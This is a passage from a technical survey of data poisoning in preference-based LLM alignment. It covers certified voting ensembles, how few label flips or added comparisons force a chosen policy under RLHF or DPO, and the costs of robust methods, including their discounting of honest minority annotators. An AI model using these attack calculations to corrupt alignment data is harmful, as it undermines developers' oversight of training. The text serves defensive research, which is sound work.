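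*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch et al., 2026) improves the guarantees by calculating how many label flips each model can withstand. An efficient algorithm then finds the fewest flips that would change enough votes. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into ten parts with this calculation gave a median guarantee 26.5% larger than splitting it into 1,000 parts without it. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide networks, whose training is mathematically equivalent to a simpler method with fixed features. For ordinary networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues have to use looser bounds.

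Voting also changes whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of bad examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs for a correct prediction. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of this limit if each model learns that efficiently. If the parts stay the same size, a dataset ten times as large gives ten times as many votes, so the attacker needs ten times as many bad examples. The near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found therefore depends on training one model on all the data. However, the ensemble also ignores genuine preferences that appear in only a few parts.

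### Certificates for preference data

Ghitu and Wicker applied partitioning to preference training by dividing HH-RLHF into 20 parts, training a language model on each with DPO, and having the 20 models vote on every token of a response. A unanimous vote withstands nine changed comparisons. For the first token, the guarantee against one change covered 86% to 95% of test prompts, depending on the model. The guarantee against nine changes covered 10% to 46%, and adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised that range to 42% to 62%.

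In these figures, any change of wording counts as a failure, even a harmless one. Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker cannot make the ensemble begin a particular unsafe response. Against nine changes, this guarantee covered 26% to 55% of prompts when prompts were considered one at a time. When the same poisoned dataset had to work on 100 prompts at once, at least 93% of them were safe.

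In practice the ensemble withstood much more poisoning than its certificate guaranteed. With 10% of the comparisons poisoned, the attack's highest success rate for any model and subject fell from 48.9% against a single model to 5.7% against the ensemble. No certificate applies at that level, because every part of the data contains poison. Each model in the ensemble was trained on the same share of poisoned examples as the single model but only a twentieth as many, which would fit the view that the number of poisoned examples matters. Voting could also explain the improvement, since a behaviour that appears in a third of the models' responses will usually be outvoted.

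Larger ensembles are possible but slow. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 small models on 100 examples each for a different task, choosing software tools. The median guarantee covered 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Reinforcement learning uses scores, and a vote gives only an order, so a developer who wants a separate reward model could take the median of the models' reward gaps. With 500 models and f corrupted parts, the median stays within about f places of the clean median in the sorted list of clean gaps, so the guarantee is tight when the models nearly agree. Existing work on certified reward learning uses a simpler setup. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) fits a linear reward on frozen BERT features to numerical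 helpfulness ratings instead of comparisons.

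## What does a corrupted reward do to the policy trained on it?

Training moves the policy, the rule by which a model chooses its responses, towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including any response whose score is too high. An attacker may therefore need to inflate the score of only one bad response, which hardly changes the reward model's average error.

### One overrated response

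Suppose a prompt has a baseline response and 100 alternatives, and annotators compare each alternative with the baseline 100 times. The baseline's reward is 0. One alternative has a true reward of 2, one has −3, and the other 98 have 0. Honest annotators prefer the best alternative to the baseline about 88 times and the worst about 5 times. An attacker flips 84 of the worst alternative's labels, which is 0.84% of the 10,000 labels in the dataset, and that alternative now wins 89 of its comparisons. Its fitted reward becomes log(89/11) = 2.09, slightly above the best alternative's 1.99.

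Averaged over the alternatives, the reward model's error is only about 0.05. But a policy that picks the highest-scoring response now earns a true reward of −3 instead of 2. The usual measure of this loss is suboptimality,

SubOpt(π) = J(π*) − J(π),

where J(π) is the average true reward of policy π and π* is the best policy. Here it is 5.

Developers usually limit such losses by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference model, typically the language model before this stage of training. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

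π_ref(response) · exp(reward/β).

If the reference model picks all 101 responses equally often, then with β = 1 the attack reduces what the policy earns by at most 0.22, but the policy would earn only 0.14 even with honest labels. With β = 0.2, the policy earns 1.99 with honest labels, and the attack reduces that by 3.1. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports a related pattern in a wide range of simulated environments, where optimising an imperfect reward beyond some point often lowers the true reward. It also derives a rule for stopping before that point.

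### Choosing for the worst case

Maximising an estimated reward can fail even without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of honest comparisons above one, the policy that maximises the maximum likelihood reward can have an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1. This can happen because a response with few comparisons may get a high score by luck, and the policy then chooses it. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic policy has a suboptimality of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons.

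A pessimistic method chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance over a confidence set, the set of rewards that are plausible given the data. Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, so the method measures each policy's performance relative to a reference policy.

Against an attacker, the confidence set must allow for false labels as well as sampling error. In the example, if the defender allows for 84 flips, then 84 of the best alternative's 88 wins could be false, which would make its reward log(4/96) = −3.2. The overrated alternative's reward could likewise be −2.9. The pessimistic policy therefore gives the baseline response, whose reward is 0 by definition. This avoids the bad response but also gives up the best one, so the policy's suboptimality is 2 instead of 5.

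### Guarantees for a fixed dataset

Mandal and colleagues develop this approach for offline learning, where the developer has a fixed dataset and can't collect more. Annotators compare trajectories, which are sequences of H states and actions, and a response to a single prompt is the case H = 1. Both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear in d features. The general method has three steps:

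1. Estimate the reward robustly, by filtering the features and then fitting a trimmed likelihood.
2. Build a confidence set around the estimate.
3. Find a pessimistic policy for that set, with the help of a reinforcement learning method that itself tolerates corrupted data.

The guarantee depends on which of three coverage conditions the data meet. Uniform coverage requires the difference features to vary in every direction by at least a fixed amount, measured by a constant ξ. The estimated reward is then close to the true one, so the algorithm can use it without a confidence set. The suboptimality is nearly proportional to ε.

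The second condition, a low relative condition number, is weaker. In every direction, it limits how much more the features may vary under the target policy than in the data, so the data can omit directions that the target policy never uses. Under this condition the estimate may be far from the truth, so the confidence set contains every reward whose average log-likelihood is within about 6εH√d of the estimate's.

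To find the worst reward in this set, the algorithm must estimate how the best achievable value changes with the reward. The reinforcement learning method returns only values, so the algorithm changes the reward slightly at random and divides the change in value by the size of the step. Dividing by a small step magnifies any error in the values, so an error of order √ε becomes one of order ε^(1/4) in the final policy.

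The third condition is a bounded generalised coverage ratio, which means that the target policy's average features must equal the data's feature covariance matrix times a vector of limited length. Mandal and colleagues then use a new reinforcement learning method that also returns its policy's average features. The search uses these as its exact slope, which brings the error back to order √ε. It also takes far fewer runs of the reinforcement learning method. For ten features, H = 1 and ε = 1%, the formulas give about 100 billion runs under the second condition and 100 under the third, ignoring constants. However, the √ε result for preference data assumes both the second and third conditions.

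| Coverage | Leading term in ε | Value at ε = 1% | Factor in d and H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ε·exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ |
| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | H^(5/4) d^(3/4) |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | H² d^(3/2) |

At ε = 1%, "nearly ε" is hardly better than √ε. The factors in the last column matter more, because they can make a bound larger than the largest possible suboptimality. Features have length at most 1 and each step's weights have length at most √d, so no policy's suboptimality can exceed 2H√d. With H = 1 and the other constants set to 1, the bound in the last row is below this limit only if ε is less than 4/d². At ε = 1%, this requires fewer than 20 features. With 4,096 features, it requires that the attacker control less than one comparison in four million.

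The other two results are also weak when there are many features. Under uniform coverage, the theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε. A difference feature has length at most 2, and its squared length of at most 4 is spread over d directions, so ξ can't exceed 4/d when H = 1. The theorem therefore covers at most 80 features at ε = 1%, and with 4,096 features ε can be at most 0.02%. Under the second condition, with 4,096 features and ε = 1%, the confidence set contains every weight vector of length up to 1.9, whatever the labels are. A policy that is pessimistic over such a set can learn very little from the data.

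These are worst-case bounds, so the methods may do better in practice. Mandal and colleagues report preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave tests on language models to future work.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal et al., 2026) extends the approach to several agents with separate rewards, where the aim is an equilibrium from which no agent gains by deviating. The bound is again nearly ε under uniform coverage, and it is √ε when the data cover only an equilibrium and each single agent's deviations from it. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of agents.

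### How few flips force a chosen policy?

An attacker can use the formula for the best policy to work backward from a chosen policy to the reward gaps that would produce it. Suppose the reference model in the running example picks each response half of the time, and the attacker wants the trained policy to pick the worse one 73.1% of the time. The fitted gap must then be −β. With β = 1, the attacker must flip 462 of the 1,000 labels. With β = 0.1, the attacker must flip 256, only 25 more than a tie requires, because a small gap changes the policy a lot when the penalty is weak.

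With many features, an attacker can choose which labels to flip. Labels affect maximum likelihood only through the sum Σ y x, so two sets of flips that change the sum equally produce the same reward. For example, suppose three comparisons have difference features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and annotators preferred the first response in each. Flipping the first two labels lowers the sum by (1, 1), and so does flipping only the third.

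*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* turns this into an optimisation problem. Let pᵢ be the honest probability that annotators prefer the first response in comparison i, and δᵢ the change that some existing attack makes to it. The cheapest equivalent attack minimises

Σ |ζᵢ|, subject to Σ ζᵢxᵢ = Σ δᵢxᵢ and 0 ≤ pᵢ + ζᵢ ≤ 1.

The attacker's problem is a linear program if the attacker can change probabilities by any amount. With one label per comparison, the attacker has to round the solution, so the resulting reward differs slightly from the one the linear program gives.

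The paper also gives a lower bound on the number of flips needed to produce the same reward as δ. Let δ̃ be the part of δ that has the form θ·xᵢ for some weights θ. The rest of δ has no effect on the reward. Any equivalent attack needs at least Σ δ̃ᵢ² / max|δ̃ᵢ| flips. When comparisons greatly outnumber features, δ̃ can be much smaller than δ, so an attacker can save many flips. In simulations, attackers saved flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

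The method removed a smaller share of the flips in attacks on language models. The original attack flipped 5% of labels to make responses longer. The method removed 8% to 13% of those flips on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, 20% to 30% on one of 160,800, and none on one of 3,820, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features. The reduced attacks were also less effective. For Phi-3.5-mini on the largest dataset, the share of labels flipped fell from 5% to about 3.5%, and the increase in response length fell from 55% to 27%. Training changed the whole network in these experiments, while the linear program assumes fixed features.

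The program finds the fewest label flips needed to reproduce one particular reward. An attacker who only wants longer responses could use many different rewards, some of which may take far fewer flips.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses attackers who add comparisons instead of flipping labels, and who can write a pair of responses with any difference feature. At the target reward, an added comparison with fitted gap x cancels x/(1 + e^x) of the honest data's pull, which is never more than 0.278. A longer difference feature doesn't help beyond x = 1.28, because the model already fits such a comparison well. In the running example, forcing a gap of exactly −1 takes about 1,660 added comparisons, compared with 462 flips.

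Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible to attack relative to RLHF as the target policy gets further from the reference model. Their argument uses a lower bound on the number of comparisons an attacker needs against DPO and an upper bound on the number needed against RLHF. The lower bound for DPO comes from an added penalty, (λ/2) times the squared distance between the policy's parameters and the reference model's. With λ = 1 and 10,000 honest comparisons, this bound is above zero only if the target is more than about 53 units from the reference model. The distance would have to exceed about 151 to prove that DPO is harder to attack than RLHF when the target reward's weights have length 1. The result therefore gives little reason to prefer DPO for large datasets. It also doesn't cover label flips, which Nika and colleagues leave to future work.

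### Feedback collected during learning

A developer may also collect preferences while the policy is learning, and the standard model of this is the dueling bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses two responses and receives one label indicating which is better. Its regret is the total amount by which the chosen responses' true rewards fall short of the best available ones. The attacker can flip up to C labels, so ε = C/T.

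*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) presents an early algorithm whose regret rises gradually with the amount of corruption and which does not require that amount as an input. It applies when the list of options is fixed and the attacker acts before seeing which pair the learner will choose.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, allow the attacker to see the chosen pair and its honest label first. Their algorithm fits a weighted maximum likelihood estimate, with less weight on comparisons whose difference features point in poorly explored directions. This limits the influence of each flip. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

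(d√T + dC)/κ,

where κ is a lower bound on the slope of σ over all gaps that can occur. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this order for every possible link function in place of σ. For σ itself, a second algorithm removes κ from the √T term but not from the corruption term, because the attacker can wait for comparisons where σ is nearly flat.

With ten features and a million rounds, d√T is 10,000, and 1,000 flips add another 10,000. So about √T flips add no more to the bound than learning from honest labels does. That is a fraction 1/√T of the data, or 0.1% here, and it shrinks as T grows. If the attacker flips a constant fraction ε of the labels, the corruption term is of order dε/κ per round, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average loss will go to zero.

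The learner must also choose in advance how many flips to tolerate. If the attacker exceeds this number, the guarantee fails and the regret may grow in proportion to T.

Flipped labels cost more if the developer cares most about rare bad outcomes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* measures a policy by its average reward over the worst fraction α of trajectories. Overrating the worst 5% of trajectories by 1 changes the overall average by 0.05, but changes the average of that worst 5% by 1. Over K episodes with one comparison each, the regret has leading terms of order

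(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα).

When α falls from 100% to 20%, the cost of learning rises by a factor of 2.2 and the cost of corruption by a factor of 5.

The paper tests the method in a small simulated task with 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and α = 20%. When the learner knew how actions lead to outcomes, average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four kinds of attack. A version that allowed for corruption but gave every comparison full weight had average regret of at least 5,367. A third version ignored corruption and sometimes had lower regret than either, because its confidence sets were smaller, but when the attacker had 80 flips, the true reward fell outside those sets in every trial.

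## What does protection cost when the labels are honest?

Robust methods have drawbacks even when every label is honest. They usually need more data than maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy. Some also distort reward gaps no matter how much data there is, and many give less weight to honest people whose preferences are in the minority.

### More labels for the same precision

An estimator's relative efficiency is the variance of the best available estimator divided by its own variance, on clean samples of the same size. Variance usually falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, so an estimator with efficiency e needs 1/e times as much data as the best one to reach the same variance.

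For n Gaussian measurements with variance 1, the mean has variance 1/n. In large samples the median has variance 1/(4nφ(0)²) = π/(2n), where φ(0) = 1/√(2π) is the normal density at its centre. The median's efficiency is therefore 2/π, or 64%, so it needs 1,571 measurements to be as precise as the mean of 1,000 measurements. The median of annotators' shares is about as efficient when each share is roughly normal.

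Huber's estimators are a compromise between the mean and the median. They penalise small errors quadratically and errors beyond a threshold δ only linearly. Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, note that these estimators approach the median as δ goes to zero and the mean as δ grows, so δ determines how much efficiency is lost. *LARP* also covers publishers who filter a dataset once for many users. In some cases, every filter leaves at least one user's method with a large error, even though some filter would make another user's method accurate.

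For logistic regression, the earlier simulation by Croux and colleagues also shows what is lost by discarding points with unusual features before fitting. The table compares average results for this weighted method and ordinary maximum likelihood (ML) over 1,000 samples of 100 points, with and without the 11 mislabelled points.

| | ML, clean | Weighted, clean | ML, contaminated | Weighted, contaminated |
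|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slope, bias | 0.003 | 0.006 | −0.119 | −0.005 |
| First slope, mean squared error | 0.0055 | 0.0103 | 0.0169 | 0.0083 |
| Second slope, bias | 0.007 | 0.010 | −0.116 | −0.006 |
| Second slope, mean squared error | 0.0048 | 0.0094 | 0.0161 | 0.0078 |
| Points classified correctly | 63.8% | 63.4% | 59.4% | 63.5% |

Croux and colleagues call the two methods "almost equivalent" on clean data. That is fair for classification, but the weighted method's efficiency in estimating the slopes is only 53% and 51%. At 52% efficiency, a developer would need about 192,000 comparisons to get the precision that maximum likelihood gets from 100,000.

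The loss is this large because points with unusual features carry the most information about the slopes. With two Gaussian features and small slopes, the 10% of points farthest from the centre carry 33% of the information. Rules that drop the longest difference features, such as Trim-K, lose information for the same reason.

Whether weighting is worthwhile depends on the sample size. For the first slope, weighting raises the squared error by 0.0048 on clean data and lowers it by 0.0086 under this attack, so it reduces the expected squared error only if the chance of such an attack is above 36%. With 1,000 points instead of 100, the variances would be a tenth as large but the bias of −0.119 would remain, so the threshold would fall to about 3%.

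### Errors that more data won't fix

If a method is biased on honest data, collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. In the running example, trimming 10% of honest labels raises the estimated gap from 1 to 1.46, and correcting for a 10% flip rate raises it to 1.32.

Common ways of cleaning labels have the same effect. Suppose three annotators label each pair in the running example and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. The better response then wins 82% of the time, and the fitted gap is 1.53. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the odds become (p/(1 − p))³, which is e³ when the true gap is 1, so the fitted gap is 3. This rule also discards 59% of the pairs. Tripling every gap doesn't change rankings, but it changes the policy just as cutting the KL penalty β to a third would. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes a related problem with aggregated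 labels, where a model gets the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not annotators agreed.

Many robust methods also need the developer to guess ε. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, work out the effect of a wrong guess when a server combines updates from n computers. Suppose f of the updates are malicious and the server's rule can withstand f̂. They measure the rule by a constant κ such that, for every set of n − f updates, the squared distance from the rule's output to the set's average is at most κ times the set's variance.

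If f̂ is too low, there may be no such κ. Suppose 80 honest updates equal 0 and 20 malicious ones equal 1. A trimmed mean that drops ten values from each end returns 0.125, although the honest updates agree perfectly. If f̂ is at least f, the rule can work, but κ cannot be below

f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With 100 updates and no attacker, this is 0.11 for f̂ = 10 and 0.67 for f̂ = 40, so the worst-case error is at least 0.33 and 0.82 standard deviations, respectively.

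### Can the data reveal ε?

In general, preference labels can't determine the reward gap between two responses when some of the labels may be malicious. If 73.1% of labels favour the better response, the gap is 1 with no attack. But it is 1.46 if 10% of the labels are malicious additions against that response, and 0.85 if that 10% were added in its favour. A developer who thinks 10% contamination is possible therefore can't rule out any gap from 0.85 to 1.46, even with a billion honest labels.

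Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, give a starker example. If 10% of labels are 1 and the rest are 0, the honest probability of a 1 could be 10%, or it could be zero with 10% contamination. A confidence interval that allows for both must be at least 0.1 long at every sample size. But if the labels are unanimous, for example all 0, and ε is known to be below one half, the interval's length shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

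Not knowing ε does much less harm to the estimate itself. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, start with any method that guarantees an error of at most f(β) whenever the assumed fraction β is at least the true one. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the method for a series of values of β, such as 20%, 10%, 5% and so on.
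2. Draw a ball of radius f(β) around each estimate.
3. Find the smallest β whose ball shares a point with all the balls for larger β, and return such a point.

The true value lies in every ball with β at or above ε, so if ε is one of the values tried, the chosen β is no larger than ε. The returned point then lies in the ball for ε, as does the true value, so the error is at most 2f(ε). A version that only checks distances between pairs of estimates is easier to compute and has an error of at most 3f(ε). *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) uses a similar procedure, which triples its error bound and makes it less than fully efficient in large clean samples.

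The procedure needs to know f. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), not knowing ε usually matters little, but it can matter when the covariance is also unknown. Jain and colleagues show why with an example in which 90% of the values are 0 and the rest are some large number. The large values could be contamination, or they could come from an uncontaminated distribution with a wide spread.

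### Not knowing how wrong the estimate is

The procedure returns a good estimate but doesn't establish how good it is, since its error bound depends on the unknown ε. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study this problem for the mean of Gaussian data. If ε is known, the best interval has a length of order 1/√n + ε. If the statistician knows only that ε is at most 5%, the best length is of order

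1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

On clean data the second term vanishes, but the first still shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. Halving the width of this interval requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion, while halving an ordinary interval takes only four times as much data.

Contamination can hide a small shift in the mean everywhere except far out in the tail. Suppose the data come from a clean Gaussian with mean 0. A Gaussian with mean 0.01 and 5% contamination can produce the same distribution up to about 5.1 standard deviations above zero. Only about one clean point in seven million lies beyond that, so a million clean points are usually not enough to rule out the shift, even though it is ten times the ordinary standard error of the mean.

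Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extended this result to d dimensions. The smallest possible confidence set has a diameter of order

1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

while a point estimate can have an error of order √(d/n) + ε without knowing ε. Their optimal set combines a one-dimensional interval for every direction, which is infeasible to compute. They also prove that a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or extremely precise ones to reach a diameter of 1/√m. Simulating that precision takes a number of samples that grows like d raised to a multiple of m. An algorithm based on matching the data's first m moments to a Gaussian's comes close to this limit. For estimation there is no such computational barrier.

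These theorems cover Gaussian means with a known covariance and ε of at most 5%. Single preference labels are harder still, because the range from 0.85 to 1.46 in the running example never shrinks.

### An honest minority fits the definition of contamination

Suppose 92% of annotators label according to a distribution P and the other 8% sincerely disagree, labelling according to M. The data then follow

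0.92P + 0.08M,

which is Huber's mixture with ε = 8% and Q = M. The definition lets Q be anything, including an honest opinion. A method that tolerates 10% contamination promises an estimate close to the reward behind P, and it can keep that promise while ignoring M.

Under Chen, Zhang and Huang's definition, the method must ignore M. For example, if 92 of 100 values are 0 and 8 are 1, a rule that can withstand ten malicious values must return exactly 0, because any 90 of the zeros have an average of 0 and no variance. It must do so although the average of all 100 values is 0.08.

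In the running example, suppose the majority's gap is 1 and the minority's is −1. Maximum likelihood gives a gap of 0.82, so the minority lowers it by 0.18. If each annotator gives 20 labels and the developer takes the median of their shares, the gap is 0.95, which removes most of the minority's influence. An attacker who controls 8% of the annotators and votes as the minority does would produce the same labels, so no method that uses only the labels can resist that attacker without also discounting the minority.

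This problem affects filters on a large scale. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that a standard error detector flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as possibly wrong. But if every pair had a true gap of 0.45, honest annotators who all shared one reward would choose the worse response 39% of the time. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports removing 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree.

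Some filters find real mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models together to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse, and human reviewers agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With a single older model, the figures were 69% and 57%. However, reviewers who share the majority's view would also approve of reversing a sincere minority label, so agreement alone doesn't show that the original label was a mistake.

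There is some evidence that filtering out disagreement also weakens training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Raters differed on about 85% of the responses. The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways:

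| Ratings used | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

The last result may simply reflect a lack of data, since only about 15% of responses had unanimous ratings. Data size less obviously explains why averaging did better than using one rater's rating, because both leave one rating per response. But averaging also reduces random error, so the experiment doesn't show that minority opinions caused the improvement.

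Losses designed for random errors may not suit real disagreement either. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) found that Robust-DPO, a loss for noisy labels, helped image generators when the noise was synthetic but not when the labels were real.

### Keeping the minority's labels

A few labels per item can show that people disagree, but not why. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied hate-speech data with three annotators per post and could not separate different standards from carelessness, since one misreading also produces a 2–1 split. In the running example, 59% of pairs with three labels would be split even if everyone had the same reward.

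Recording who gave each label provides more evidence, because 20 labels from one person show whether that person consistently differs from the others. Cho and colleagues prove that with m labels from each source, the confidence interval for an unknown ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m. But the developer has to keep personal records, and the people who most need protection may benefit least. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models that predict individual annotators do better for people with popular opinions, and that more labels from a person brought no significant improvement.

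A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does so by keeping only the minority labels that contradict a general reward model, the same labels a robust filter would remove first. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), group-aware training raised accuracy on film ratings from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 12.5 to 11.3 points. The accuracy gain vanished when group labels were random. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that real preferences may not form stable groups and that group membership can be unclear.

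Separate models are also easier to attack. If 100,000 labels all concern the running example's pair, the 8% minority supplies 8,000 of them. A model trained on only those 8,000 has standard errors about 3.5 times as large as a model trained on all the labels. An attacker can reverse its ranking of the pair by flipping about 1,850 labels, compared with 19,400 for the pooled model.

### Repeats or new comparisons?

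With a fixed budget, every repeated label is one fewer new comparison. Suppose the developer wants the average share of labels favouring one kind of response, the average is 73.1%, and the true share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance between pairs is then 0.04, and the average variance of a label within a pair is 0.157. If the developer buys B labels and puts R on each pair, the variance of the estimated average is

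(0.04R + 0.157)/B.

Two labels per pair are 83% as efficient as one, and five are 55% as efficient. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern when people rated documents to rank systems: one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2. That experiment tested evaluation, not reward training, and did not include an attacker.

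Labeling each pair several times also leaves more topics out of the data. With 100,000 labels, a developer can label 100,000 pairs once or 20,000 pairs five times. If a topic comes up in one pair in 20,000, the chance that the dataset misses it is 0.7% with one label per pair and 37% with five.
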